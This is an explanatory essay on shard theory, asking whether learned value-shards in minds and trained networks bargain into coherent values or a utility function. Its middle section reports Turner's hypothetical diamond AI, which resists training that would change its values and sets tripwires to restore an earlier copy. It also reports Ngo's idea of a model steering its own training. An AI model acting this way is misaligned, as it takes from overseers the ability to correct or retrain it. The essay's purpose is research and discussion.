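# Shard negotiation: do competing value-shards bargain their way into coherent values?

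## What shards are and how they bid for actions

Shard theory is an account of how a mind that learns from reward comes to have values. It holds that people and trained neural networks have many learned influences on their decisions, called shards, rather than a single master goal. Each shard is active in some situations and dormant in most others. Someone may have one shard that pulls towards sweets and another that pulls towards staying fit. The negotiation hypothesis is one account of how such conflicts might lead to coherent values. It proposes that shards at first only compete over actions but begin to strike deals as the mind grows smarter, and that the mind makes its values more coherent by reflecting on them.

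The theory comes from *Shard Theory* (2022), a series of essays that Quintin Pope, Alex Turner, Charles Foster and Logan Smith began to publish online in July 2022. The central essay, *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, appeared that September. It was written by Pope and Turner, who was then a postdoc at CHAI, a research centre for AI safety, and it defines human values as contextually activated influences on decision-making that are formed by reinforcement events. As early as August 2022, David Udell's *Shard Theory: An Overview* described shards as players in a negotiation game, and Turner later called the final agreement a "values handshake".

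In reinforcement learning, when a learner's actions lead to a reward signal, the training procedure changes the learner so that the computations behind those actions are more likely to run again. Credit assignment is the process of choosing which computations to strengthen, and it can be very crude. Udell guesses that the older parts of the brain might strengthen whatever ran in the last 30 seconds, except what was already running just before that, which would strengthen many irrelevant twitches along with the useful movements. A world model is the learner's internal picture of its surroundings, which it can use to predict what an action will lead to. A utility function scores outcomes the same way in every context, and an expected-utility maximiser picks the option with the highest average score.

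A shard is a context-activated influence on decisions, built up by similar past reinforcement events. Its components, which can be as small as a single if-then rule, are called subshards. "Context" here means the inputs inside the mind that activate a shard, so two people standing in the same kitchen can be in quite different contexts. The input may be a thought. On the podcast AXRP (2023), Pope gave the example of a shard that activates when someone is thinking in a rude way and pushes their next thoughts away from rudeness, with no outward sign.

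An example from the same conversation shows why shard theorists are unhappy with utility functions as a description of people. The host, Daniel Filan, brought up people who keep Oreos out of reach because they know they would eat them. Pope replied that this makes little sense for someone with one fixed utility for eating Oreos and another for being fit, because that person would weigh the two, act on the result and gain nothing by hiding the Oreos. It makes sense if seeing an Oreo switches on a shard that is otherwise dormant. Shards that are active during abstract thought about health can then steer towards situations in which the Oreo shard stays off.

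### From a reflex to a plan

Pope and Turner explain how shards form with the example of a baby and a pouch of juice. When the baby happens to get some juice into its mouth, hard-wired circuitry responds to the sugar, and credit assignment strengthens the computations that came just before, such as those that moved its hand to the pouch. After enough repetitions, the baby has a reflex to grab a juice pouch and drink whenever one is in front of it. This reflex is a subshard of what will become the juice shard.

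Meanwhile the baby is building a world model, mostly by predicting what it will see and feel next. Suppose the model now represents juice behind the baby, and the baby happens to turn around. It sees the pouch, grabs it by the old reflex, and gets the sugar. This time credit assignment strengthens the turning as well as the grabbing. Before long the baby turns around because its world model places juice there, so the behaviour is now triggered by something more like a belief than by the sight of juice.

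Reinforcement can also produce a crude planner. A rule such as "if this movement will probably bring juice into view, make it" tends to lead to reward, so reinforcement strengthens it. The baby already has most of what it needs to follow such a rule, because it has been learning to predict the effects of its own movements anyway.

Things other than juice also trigger reward. In CHAI's summary, the example is a friend's smile. The reward strengthens whatever thoughts led to the smile, such as the decision to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke, and a "friendship-shard" forms. A baby near both juice and a friendly adult may therefore have two shards active at once but be unable to pursue both. Pope and Turner describe what happens next as bidding. When the juice shard activates, it fires in a way that in the past made plans ending in juice more likely. This push for or against a plan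 is a bid. The juice shard bids for plans that end in juice according to the world model, not necessarily for plans that trigger the sugar circuitry. On AXRP, Pope compared reward to a chisel that shapes the learner's values but is not itself what the learner values.

If the two bids are about equal, the baby may turn towards the juice, then back towards the adult, then towards the juice again. Pope and Turner expect training to remove most of this dithering, because a baby that dithers gets neither the juice nor the smile. The computations that kept changing course earn no reinforcement, while those that carried one plan through do. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, a later breakdown of the theory, similarly argues that repeated changes of plan are bad for all the shards, so plans become steadier over time and gain the support of many active shards.

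Ordinary training therefore produces some coherence before shards make any deals, so a mind that acts consistently is not yet evidence of bargaining. But this coherence is probably limited. Reinforcement can punish dithering that happens within the window of credit assignment, which is 30 seconds in Udell's sketch. A baby turning back and forth between juice and an adult falls well inside that window. Udell also mentions people who alternate between binge drinking and carefully avoiding the bar, and it is hard to see how so short a window would eliminate a cycle that can take days or weeks.

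Pope and Turner warn against reading too much into the word "bid". Shards are not full subagents, meaning small minds with their own plans, and most of them optimise only in the sense that a thermostat or a bacterium does. A thermostat keeps a room near a set temperature without any model of the future. A bid is just the effect that reinforcement has trained a piece of circuitry to have, and it implies no intention or strategy.

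A more basic doubt is whether a trained network contains separate shards at all. Beren (2022), in *ML Interpretation Shard Theory*, restates the theory as the claim that training tends to build several loosely coupled circuits in a network, each of which produces some behaviour that earned reward in the past. Each circuit activates to the degree that the present situation resembles those in which its behaviour was rewarded, and the circuits compete through something like a softmax, a function that turns a set of scores into probabilities that add up to one. But Beren points out that a network might instead do all the sorting at the input end, settle on one reading of the situation, and then produce only the action that goes with it. Or everything might be so entangled that each reward changes the whole network a little, which Beren calls the "one-big-circuit" view. If that view is right,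 "bidding" is at best a loose summary of behaviour, and there are no separate shards that could later bargain. Beren thought the evidence from real networks was mixed.

### How the bids add up

Suppose that separate shards do exist. To predict what a mind will do, one still has to know how strong each bid is and how the bids combine. *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* is an attempt to put numbers on this. It imagines an agent with two shards, one that favours eating doughnuts and one that favours being thin, and gives each a certain amount of bidding power in each context:

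| Context | Doughnut shard | Thinness shard |
|---|---|---|
| Doughnut in the room | 10 | 1 |
| Doughnut in an adjacent room | 5 | 1 |
| Mirror in the room | 1 | 10 |
| Unremarkable room | 1 | 1 |

When only a doughnut is present, the doughnut shard wins by ten to one, and when only a mirror is present, it loses by the same ratio. When several contexts are present, the result is unclear because the post offers both adding and multiplying as ways to combine them and doesn't specify which to use.

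The rule for combining the numbers can change what the agent does, even when the shards, contexts and bidding power stay the same. Suppose a room has a mirror in it and each of two adjacent rooms has a doughnut. If the numbers add, the doughnut shard has 1 + 5 + 5 = 11 and the thinness shard has 10 + 1 + 1 = 12, so the agent stays away from the doughnuts. If they multiply, the doughnut shard has 1 × 5 × 5 = 25 and the thinness shard has 10 × 1 × 1 = 10, so the agent goes to get one.

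The post also leaves open whether a second doughnut should count as much as the first, though it tentatively suggests that it should count for less. If the second doughnut counts for nothing, the thinness shard wins under both rules, by 11 to 6 and by 10 to 5.

*Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* describes a more definite rule. Each active shard contributes a log probability (the logarithm of a probability) for the actions it favours, the network adds these up in its last layer, and a softmax turns the totals into the probability of each action. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying the original numbers, so the rule doesn't quite settle whether bids are added or multiplied. If the figures in the table are the scores that enter the softmax, then 11 against 12 gives the agent about a 73% chance of staying away. If the scores are the logarithms of those figures, the agent has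 about a 71% chance of going for a doughnut. The formula therefore needs a definition of a unit of bidding power. If the agent drew afresh from such odds at every step, it would switch back and forth between the two plans, which is the dithering that training is supposed to remove. Either a trained agent's bids are much more lopsided than this, or something keeps a plan going once it is under way.

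When Lawrence Chan condensed the theory into nine theses in December 2022, shard theorists had, as far as Chan could tell, made no specific claims about what form bids take, how much weight each shard has, how the planner works, or how the bids combine into an action. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* goes further with its softmax rule, but its verdict on the rule is "I don't know", and it calls for looking inside real networks to find out. The field does not seem to have agreed on anything more precise since. *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, which reopened the subject on LessWrong in a discussion still active in March 2026, took Chan's nine theses as the statement of the theory, including the bare claim that active shards bid for plans.

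With so much left open, any behaviour can easily be explained after the fact by saying that some shard outbid the others. A commenter on the doughnut model raised more or less this worry, and the reply gave a sensible test. Suppose a modeller proposes some shards and contexts for an agent that searches a maze for cheese. The proposal fails if no consistent function from contexts to bids predicts what the agent does. It also fails if the only function that works is a long list of situations and the agent's move in each, since that compresses nothing. The test can reliably rule out proposals only if the modeller fixes the combining rule in advance, because a modeller who can switch between adding and multiplying can fit both outcomes in the room with the mirror.

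### Bidding is not yet bargaining

Shards don't need to look ahead to bid for actions. In the doughnut model, the contexts set the bids, the rule combines them, and the action with the higher total wins, so even something as simple as a thermostat could take part. Bargaining requires much more. Each party must prefer the deal to what it would get without one, so something in the mind has to predict both outcomes. There also has to be some way to ensure the deal is kept.

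Suppose the two shards could agree on one doughnut every Saturday and none on other days. Both might do better than by competing in every room. But when the agent walks into a room with a doughnut on Sunday, the bids are ten to one again, because the bidding model gives the agreement no weight.

Foresight alone doesn't produce a deal either. The person who hides the Oreos is looking ahead, but the Oreo shard stays inactive, without agreeing to anything or getting anything in return.

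Shard theorists differ on how farsighted shards are. In the discussion under the doughnut model, a commenter asked whether shards are supposed to be reasonably farsighted, like standard expected-utility maximisers, and the answer was "Basically, yes." That is hard to reconcile with Pope and Turner's thermostats. In Udell's intermediate view, a small shard may only run a rote sequence when a certain input appears, while a large one can be intelligent enough to negotiate. The doughnut model tentatively suggests that shards may have access to one another's plans, and perhaps even to commitment devices, which are ways to bind themselves in advance. According to the post, humans have both, but existing reinforcement-learning agents may be too simple to have commitment devices.

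## How bidding is supposed to become bargaining

Bargaining requires foresight, and in David Udell's *Shard Theory* overview, shards acquire it as they grow. At first they accept whatever the other shards do. By adulthood, some shards have absorbed many subshards, draw on a richer world model and are active in many more situations. Udell thinks these are "intelligent enough to scheme at the other shards". The shards share one brain and can affect things only through their connections with each other, the body's movements and the brain's training on its own predictions. Udell therefore models the large shards as players in a negotiation game that mixes conflict with coordination.

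One of Udell's examples is a student who has an offer from a top law school and dislikes their own egotistical streak. A lawyer's salary would help with the student's other goals, but the student expects life at the school to keep rewarding the egotistical shard and so strengthen it. The other shards therefore combine to turn the offer down "while they still have a veto". Udell gives the same explanation for why most people avoid heroin. They can foresee that the drug would massively strengthen a heroin shard, and that a mind under its control would do nothing for their other values.

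Both examples involve foresight, but neither is a bargain, because the Oreo shard and the egotistical shard get nothing in return. This kind of containment can also break down suddenly. Udell suggests that people who swing between binge drinking and avoiding the bar have a coalition of shards that keeps a drinking shard inactive by avoiding anything to do with alcohol. When a reminder gets through anyway, the drinking shard activates and takes over.

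Udell's account of moral reflection is closer to bargaining. In it, shards that negotiate well might look for a single policy that they all follow whenever they are active. The policy has to satisfy each capable shard in the situations where that shard applies, and it can do anything elsewhere. Udell compares this search to moral philosophy, in which people test general principles against their intuitions about particular cases to find one that fits them all.

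Quintin Pope described a similar process in more detail in an early comment about the theory. Suppose someone has shards against stealing and killing, which are little help in choosing a charity. Classical utilitarianism, the view that one should bring about the greatest total welfare, offers guidance there. But it also has implications for stealing and killing, so a new utilitarian shard could displace the old ones in situations they already handle well. Pope imagines a search for cases in which the old and new shards disagree. In each case, the mind changes the new shard, limits its scope or, if neither works, rejects it. Both sides gain, because the old shards get help in an unfamiliar domain and the new shard gets to exist. Pope leaves open which part of the mind would carry out the search.

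### Turner's values handshake

In October 2022, Alex Turner gave the fullest account of how shards might reach a deal, in a story about an AI that people train to value diamonds. The AI earns reward by approaching diamonds and develops a strong diamond shard, along with others for things such as power, games and human approval. Turner made up the details and expected many of them to be wrong.

The AI first learns to predict its own behaviour, because what it observes next depends partly on what it does. Turner gives the example of a person who wants pretzels only when they are near some. If this person plans to walk past a bag of pretzels on their way out of the house, but doesn't know that the bag will activate their pretzel shard, they will wrongly predict that they will leave without eating any. An AI that keeps training on its own predictions should therefore learn which situations activate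 which of its shards.

It also learns to predict how further training will change it. A plan that would weaken the diamond shard would lead to fewer diamonds, so the diamond shard bids against it. By this point the AI can read and edit its own network, and Turner suggests that it might set up tripwires that restore an earlier copy if its values drift too far. It doesn't have to resist every change. Pope said on AXRP that people want to go on being good, but someone who is better at Python than JavaScript wouldn't mind a pill that improved their JavaScript until it was better than their Python.

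Once the AI understands itself this well, it can notice when its shards interfere with each other. Suppose a subshard for seeing diamonds sends the AI to look at some nearby, which makes it miss a brief chance to acquire 100 more somewhere else. If the AI instead acquired the distant diamonds first and looked at the nearby ones afterwards, the subshard for acquiring diamonds would gain a great deal, and the subshard for seeing them would lose only some time. If the delay doesn't matter, the change is a Pareto improvement, meaning that at least one party gains and none loses.

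The AI then rewrites itself to follow one policy across all such situations, which is the values handshake. Turner describes the outcome as a utility function, but that needs a separate argument. Only shards active at the time take part in the handshake, so a dormant shard doesn't influence the policy that will govern it.

Turner's example is an easy case. Both subshards can get almost everything they want if the AI does things in the right order, so neither has much to gain by breaking the agreement. An agreement is harder to keep when each side has to give something up.

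### What could make a deal hold

A simple example, invented here for illustration and not taken from Turner, shows the difficulty. An agent has a dog shard and a diamond shard, and each controls the agent in its own context. In the dog context, the dog shard can take 3 dog-units, or it can share, which produces 2 dog-units and 2 diamond-units. The diamond context is the mirror image. The agent meets each context once, and the table shows the dog shard's total in dog-units followed by the diamond shard's total in diamond-units:

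| | Diamond shard shares | Diamond shard takes all |
|---|---|---|
| Dog shard shares | 4, 4 | 2, 5 |
| Dog shard takes all | 5, 2 | 3, 3 |

If the dog and diamond shards both share, each gets 4 instead of 3. But each shard gets 1 more by taking everything, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each party does better by defecting even though both would do better if they both cooperated. So the two shards may end up with 3 each even if they can see the benefits of sharing.

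Self-modification is the most direct solution. If the agent rewrites its behaviour in both contexts at once, neither shard can defect later. But self-modification also makes a betrayal permanent. An agent that edits itself in a dog context, with only the dog shard active, might install a policy of always going for dogs. Turner calls this kind of danger an "internal coup". People can't edit their brains like this, so their deals would need some other support.

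Training could also produce sharing if reward came after both contexts and depended on the two totals, and if credit assignment reached back far enough to strengthen the tendency to share. But then the reward would have selected the policy, and the shards need not have agreed to anything. The AI researcher Richard Ngo raises a mixed case in *Value systematization* (2023). A model might work out which new values would best fit its existing ones, intending training to build the conclusion into its weights. The model would need to understand its own training well enough to steer it.

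The psychiatrist George Ainslie has proposed a mechanism that works without self-editing. He starts from experiments in which people and other animals discount delayed rewards hyperbolically. A reward of size A after a delay of D is worth A/(1 + kD) now, where k measures impatience. If k is 1 per day, 5 units today are worth more than 9 units tomorrow, which are worth only 9/2 = 4.5 units now.

Now suppose the person will face the same choice today, tomorrow and the day after, and treats today's choice as a sign of how they will choose on the other days. Three impatient choices are worth 5 + 2.5 + 1.67 = 9.17, while three patient ones are worth 4.5 + 3 + 2.25 = 9.75, so the person prefers to be patient. Ainslie thinks personal rules work this way. Someone who has resolved not to eat chocolate on weekdays loses little by eating one bar, but doing so gives them reason to expect that they will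 break the rule tomorrow too.

Similar reasoning could sustain a deal between shards if the dog and diamond contexts keep alternating. By sharing, the dog shard gives up 1 unit now and gains 2 units in the next diamond context. If one lapse would end the sharing for good, sharing is worthwhile as long as the next occasion counts at least half as much as the present one. The mind wouldn't need a separate mechanism to enforce the deal, because the dog shard already bids for plans that the world model predicts will lead to dogs. The world model only has to predict that taking everything now will mean fewer dogs later.

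That prediction depends on the mind keeping an accurate record of what it has done. In *Willpower and Personal Rules*, the economists Bénabou and Tirole study how self-serving memories and explanations of one's own behaviour limit this kind of self-control. Someone who can forget a lapse, or blame it on an unusual day, can break the rule without expecting to break it again. Shards could presumably break a deal in the same way. Ainslie's theory gives a reason to think that deals within one mind can last, but it leaves open what mental machinery makes the predictions, so it doesn't show that shards make such deals.

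### The missing middle

All of this assumes that shards can make deals. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher and forecaster, objected that shard theory starts with simple rules, such as going to a diamond when one is nearby, and ends with shards that have beliefs and desires and negotiate with each other, but explains too little of what happens in between. Researchers already expected AI systems to begin as collections of crude heuristics and end up as rational agents, but didn't know how the change would happen. In Kokotajlo's view, shard theory leaves the same question unanswered about the shards inside a system.

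Turner replied that the hole was somewhat smaller than Kokotajlo made out "but still substantial". In support, Turner cited the baby-and-juice example, in which reinforcement builds a crude planner out of reflexes. Turner also doubted that rational agents were quite the right model for shards, but was confused about how shards are and aren't agentic.

The juice example partly explains how bidding could become bargaining, since the baby ends up acting on predictions. But predicting that turning its head will bring juice into view is much easier than predicting what a rival shard will do next month, or what that shard would accept in exchange for doing something else.

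Ngo was harsher in 2024, calling shard theory "not a theory, or even a hypothesis". Ngo thought it mostly restated the common assumption that neural networks are just sets of heuristics. Ngo did see a useful version of the idea, in which heuristics combine into subagents and these combine into larger ones, becoming more goal-directed at each level. Marvin Minsky had pictured the mind in a similar way in *The Society of Mind*. But Ngo argued that shard theorists, in their eagerness to deny that people are utility maximisers, ignored the most interesting question, which was how rational agents emerge from collections of shards.

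Turner denied ignoring the question, having once written about it in some detail. Turner also mentioned the diamond story, a less closely related discussion of how an agent might come to have a utility function. Turner admitted that he "got stuck and burned out" before getting past introductory material, and had come to think that further theory mattered less while it was unclear whether real systems form multiple shards.

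Perhaps the shards don't need much foresight. In Turner's story, the diamond shard works through a planner. The planner proposes part of a plan, the world model predicts the consequences, and the diamond shard pushes for changes that would lead to more diamonds. If all the shards use the same planner, each can stay fairly simple, because the shared machinery predicts what the others will do.

This narrows the gap but also changes what "bargaining" means. The planner looks for a plan that enough shards support, and the shards only react to the plans it proposes. The result is a bargain only if a shard can block a plan that would leave it worse off than no deal. If the other shards can always outbid it, the process is closer to a majority vote.

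### Other routes to coherence

A mind could also become coherent without a bargain. One way to tell the difference is to check whether the weaker shards end up better off than they would have been without one, since a bargain should benefit every party.

They do much worse in the takeover that Lawrence Chan describes in the fifth of the nine theses. Chan calls a shard agentic if it pursues its goal strategically in every context. An agentic health shard steers a person away from the candy store, so the candy shard doesn't activate and gets no reinforcement. The health shard stays useful and keeps growing, while the candy shard slowly loses influence. Chan adds that regularisation, which in many training methods favours simpler networks, may speed this up by removing circuits that do little. The student who turns down law school uses the same tactic against the egotistical shard.

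In the dog and diamond example, a shard may prefer takeover to a deal. Sharing gives the dog shard 4 units over two contexts, but it would get 6 if it could steer the agent into two dog contexts and take everything in both. Bargaining is therefore attractive only if no shard can easily control which contexts come up. This is awkward for Udell's account, because the large, farsighted shards that are best able to negotiate are also best able to control the contexts.

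In *Value systematization*, Ngo defines the term as learning to represent one's previous values as special cases of simpler and broader values. The process trades off simplicity against preserving existing values and goals, which Ngo calls conservatism. Someone might begin by valuing honesty for its own sake, become a utilitarian, decide that honesty matters only when it is useful, and start lying whenever lying does more good. Ngo writes that negotiations between shards might similarly produce coalitions that leave some shards with almost no power. Training could then remove those shards entirely. If all but one of an AI's values fit under a single broad value, the remaining one adds a lot of complexity, and a pressure towards simplicity may remove it.

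A commenter asked why a mind that cares about X, Y and Z would rewrite itself to care about W instead, just because W is a simple principle that generates all three. It could use W as a shortcut and keep checking that its plans still served X, Y and Z. Ngo replied that the old values are often too poorly defined to preserve. Someone with two moral rules may have no way to decide what to do when they conflict, and may not even be clear on what the rules cover, such as what counts as lying. A broader value can settle such questions, and Ngo expects highly capable minds to notice and correct the parts of their thinking that don't make sense.

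Still, the commenter pointed out that when people's rules conflict, they hesitate and then choose one. Another commenter suggested that the mind might record an exception for such cases, much as a chess player's rules become more fine-grained with experience. Ngo's reply is a good reason for a mind to fill the gaps in its values, but it can often do that without replacing the values it has. Ngo also notes that people rarely feel an urge to systematise their taste in food, and that AIs may systematise their values much less than people do.

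Deliberate reasoning might play a larger role than any of these accounts allow. An argument for utilitarianism can persuade someone to stop donating to their local community, even though a new utilitarian shard should be much too weak to outbid a habit formed in childhood. Someone trapped in a totalitarian state can work out which values the authorities want to see and display those, whatever shards they actually have. A proposal on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research forum, explains such cases with a planner that tries to satisfy the mind's shards as a whole. Many shards are only reflexes or habits, so the planner first has to translate them into values, which the proposal compares to compiling.

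Often more than one translation is reasonable. Someone who panics at the sight of a spider can treat the panic as an unwanted reflex and try to get rid of it, or conclude that they dislike spiders. Someone brought up with strict moral habits can interpret them as duties or as rules of thumb for making people happy. The strength of the shards doesn't determine which interpretation the planner chooses, and a bad argument can lead it to the wrong one.

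Under the proposal, the planner might consist of the most advanced shards, which have agreed on a policy to follow whenever they are in control. That would be very close to Udell's common rule. But a fear of spiders couldn't take part in such an agreement, because it can't predict what the other shards will do or hold out for better terms. If they decide that the fear is a nuisance, they can send the person to therapy to get rid of it.

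## Do gains from a deal lead to one utility function, and which one?

In Turner's story, the shards end up with a single utility function. The usual reason for expecting this is the coherence argument that an agent whose choices conflict can lose by its own standards and so has reason to change. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives the classic case of someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Starting with A, they will pay a cent to swap it for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. They end up with A again, three cents poorer, even if they knew about all the offers in advance.

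Shards can cause such losses even when nobody exploits them. Suppose that a mind gives up 3 diamond-units for 1 dog-unit in dog contexts, and 3 dog-units for 1 diamond-unit in diamond contexts. After one of each trade, it has 2 fewer units of each. It could avoid the loss by trading at the same rate in every context. A utility function over dogs and diamonds would make it do this, because it fixes how much of one is worth how much of the other.

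### A utility function the shards would accept

Turner applied the argument to shards in an exchange with Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety. Dai asked whether a mind made of shards would eventually become something like an expected-utility maximiser, either because the shards reach a compromise or because some of them take over. Turner thought many such minds would, but called this "a somewhat mild statement".

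Turner's example is a mind that cares about dogs and diamonds. Its dog shard makes it daydream about dogs at work, so it does worse in life and ends up with fewer dogs and fewer diamonds. Daydreaming is a dominated strategy, meaning some alternative is at least as good in every respect the mind cares about and better in at least one. Given time and enough ability to modify the mind, both shards would favor removing the daydreaming.

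But the shards judge any proposed utility function by what they already want. Turner imagines one that gives its highest score to a universe filled half with tiny dog-like objects and half with tiny diamond-like ones. If the shards can foresee that outcome, they will reject the function. Turner sees a utility function as a rule of thumb that a mind adopts to serve its existing values, and the mind wouldn't spend much effort working out what to do in strange situations it doesn't expect.

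Dai wondered why the mind would stop at a rule of thumb. If it explicitly maximised a function that represented both values, the shards would never interfere with each other, even in unforeseen situations. The mind could also merge more easily with similar agents. Dai then asked what would happen if the shards, which may not be very smart, chose a bad function, or if competition forced AIs to become maximisers before they were ready. Even a function that suits an AI's shards might be bad for people.

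Dai's first two questions are in tension. An explicit utility function can prevent conflict in unforeseen situations only because it already scores them, and the shards had no chance to check those scores. Turner's safeguard has the same limit. The shards can easily reject a universe full of dog-like objects, but they can't bid against a flaw that appears only in a situation they never considered.

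### What the weights leave open

Suppose the shards do settle on a utility function. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that a group's utility function must be a weighted sum of its members' functions, plus a constant, if each member's preferences fit an expected-utility function, the group's preferences do too, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is.

A related result doesn't assume that the group has a utility function. Each policy available to the mind can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its expected scores for dogs and for diamonds. If the mind can also choose between policies at random, the points fill a shape with no dents. A policy is Pareto-efficient if no other policy is better for one shard without being worse for the other. Such policies lie on the shape's outer edge, so each one maximises some weighted sum of the two scores.

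Both results require each party to already have a utility function, including a way to compare gambles. Most shards don't have one. For example, a reflex to grab a juice pouch doesn't rank a sure pouch against a one-in-three chance of four pouches, so it has no utility to multiply by a weight until some other part of the mind translates the reflex into a value.

Even for shards that qualify, efficiency doesn't determine the weights. In the earlier dog and diamond example, each shard gets 4 if both share and 3 if neither does. If only one shares, it gets 2 and the other gets 5. Let w be the weight on dogs and 1 − w the weight on diamonds. Sharing in both contexts scores 4 whatever w is. The policy that gives the dog shard 5 and the diamond shard 2 scores 5w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 3w, which is more than 4 only if w is above 2/3. The opposite policy scores more than 4 only if w is below 1/3. Any weight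 in between leads to sharing. A mind with w = 0.4 and another with w = 0.6 would therefore behave identically here, but choose differently between 1 dog-unit and 1 diamond-unit.

With a weight of 0.7, the lopsided policy scores 4.1 and beats sharing. A mind that follows it is coherent, and no other policy is one that both shards would prefer. But the diamond shard gets 2, and it would have got 3 without a deal. It would refuse this policy in a bargain, though it might end up with it in a takeover. So finding that a mind has a consistent utility function wouldn't show that its shards had bargained.

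Requiring both shards to gain rules out some outcomes but still leaves several. If the mind tosses a coin between sharing and the lopsided policy, the dog shard averages 4.5 and the diamond shard 3. That is the most the dog shard can get without leaving the diamond shard worse off than under no deal. Both shards could accept any efficient split from this one to its mirror image, where the dog shard averages 3 and the diamond shard 4.5. A weight of 0.5 doesn't mean equal treatment either, since nothing establishes that one dog-unit equals one diamond-unit.

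When both sides would accept any of several splits, each has a reason to hold out for the one it likes best. A research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) describes how this can go wrong between two AIs. Each AI commits its successor to demanding 60% of some resource before it can see that the other has done the same, and the demands can't both be met. Shards that share a planner would probably notice such a clash in time, but shards that are never active together might not.

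The split also matters to everyone the mind affects. One critic of shard theory worried that an AI's shards might leave human values only a small share of the universe. Turner replied that the more interests are at the bargaining table, the more likely some are aligned with ours. His argument is a reason to expect human values to get some weight, but it doesn't establish how much.

Fixed weights are also efficient only if the parties agree about the facts. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, imagine a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure that it is green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this to an even split, which gives each of them 20. No fixed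 weights can produce this policy, because the robot would have to favour Alice in one case and Bob in the other.

Critch and Russell prove that an efficient agent must instead shift the weights according to how well each party predicted the agent's observations. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the weights become proportional to 0.9 and 0.1, and Alice gets the whole cake. For shards, the result depends on whether they have separate beliefs. If they all rely on one world model, they make the same predictions and the weights don't change. If each made its own predictions, an efficient deal would give more weight to the shard that predicted better. An observer might mistake this for value drift, and the losing shard would have a strong reason to back out.

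### Minds that leave options unranked

The coherence argument is weaker against a mind that can't rank some options. The philosopher Elliott Thornley gives the example of choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone indifferent between them would take the egg if it came with an extra dollar, but someone who can't rank them might still have no preference. The completeness axiom of expected-utility theory rules this out by requiring an agent, for any two options, to prefer one or be indifferent between them.

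John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that incomplete preferences can be sensible. For example, an agent might refuse to swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, and also refuse the reverse swap. A committee would behave this way if one member wanted pepperoni, another wanted mushrooms, and each could veto any change. Wentworth showed that such a committee can represent any set of preferences over finitely many options, as long as the preferences contain no cycles.

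This result is about how to describe choices, so it doesn't show that a mind is made of shards. A mind with no parts could have the same gaps in its preferences. The committee also differs from a group of shards because every member has a veto, while a weak shard gets outbid.

In February 2023, Thornley challenged the use of coherence theorems more broadly. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had proved that an agent's preferences fit an expected-utility function if and only if they satisfy four axioms, one of which is completeness. Their theorem does not show that an agent that violates an axiom will lose anything. Showing that requires a money pump, and Thornley argued that agents can easily escape the money pump for completeness.

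Suppose someone has the egg and a dollar. They swap both for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone. They had no preference against either swap, but they have lost a dollar. Thornley's solution is never to choose anything you like less than an option you turned down earlier. Under this rule, the person keeps the album, because they like the egg alone less than the egg and the dollar they gave up. If they can foresee their later choices and their preferences are transitive (so that preferring A to B and B to C means preferring A to C), they can always follow the rule without acting against a preference.

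A commenter objected that coherence theorems do exist, and proved that if an agent can put a price on every possible swap and nobody can pump money out of it, its preferences must be transitive. But as the commenter acknowledged, an agent that can price every swap already has complete preferences. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), Wentworth later considered an agent that lives in a fully predictable world and cares only about the state of that world at one final time. It isn't clear how this would apply to a shard that pulls towards being with a friend right now.

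By then Wentworth had changed sides. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had pointed out that the members of a committee could sign contracts with each other. Wentworth and David Lorell developed this argument in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), where they have to agree on a pizza and value the toppings as follows:

| Topping | Lorell | Wentworth |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
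| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But Wentworth vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom. Under the contract, each gives up that veto. Together they then have a complete ranking, with pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom third.

To see the gain, suppose that they are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy. Someone then offers them anchovy for the mushroom pizza, or pepperoni for the anchovy one. They have four possible plans:

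| Plan | Lorell's average | Wentworth's average |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | 2 | 1.5 |
| Accept both swaps | 2.5 | 2 |
| Accept only mushroom for anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Accept only anchovy for pepperoni | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Without a contract they refuse both swaps, and with one they accept both and each gains 0.5. If they started with anchovy 80% of the time, the same contract would lower Lorell's average from 2.6 to 2.2. Wentworth and Lorell propose randomising to fix this. If Lorell gives up the veto with a probability of only 1/4, they end up with anchovy as often as before and with pepperoni instead of mushroom the rest of the time, and both gain 0.2.

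The contract has to be binding, because whichever pizza the parties start with, one of them would do better by using the veto after all. Wentworth and Lorell also assume that the parties agree about which offers are likely and that the bargaining doesn't break down. They note that, oddly, the parties in their model think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. They suggest this could make sense if a designer or a training process adjusts the preferences beforehand. In that case training, rather than a deal, would have completed the preferences.

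For shards that score outcomes separately, the contract is an ordinary bargain. A single mind with gaps in its preferences is a harder case. The contract changes mushroom to anchovy or anchovy to pepperoni, and the mind doesn't rank the two pizzas in either pair. Refusing therefore never leaves it with a pizza it likes less than the one it would have got by signing, even though signing gives it better odds overall. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that it should still choose the better odds. If they are right, a rational mind would sign, but a mind shaped by reinforcement may not reason this way.

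Sami Petersen replied to Wentworth and Lorell in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). Under Petersen's rule, an agent chooses any available plan that no other plan strictly beats, then sticks to plans that pass the same test as it goes along. Petersen proved that such an agent avoids sure losses and doesn't pass up sure gains, even under uncertainty, while its preferences stay incomplete.

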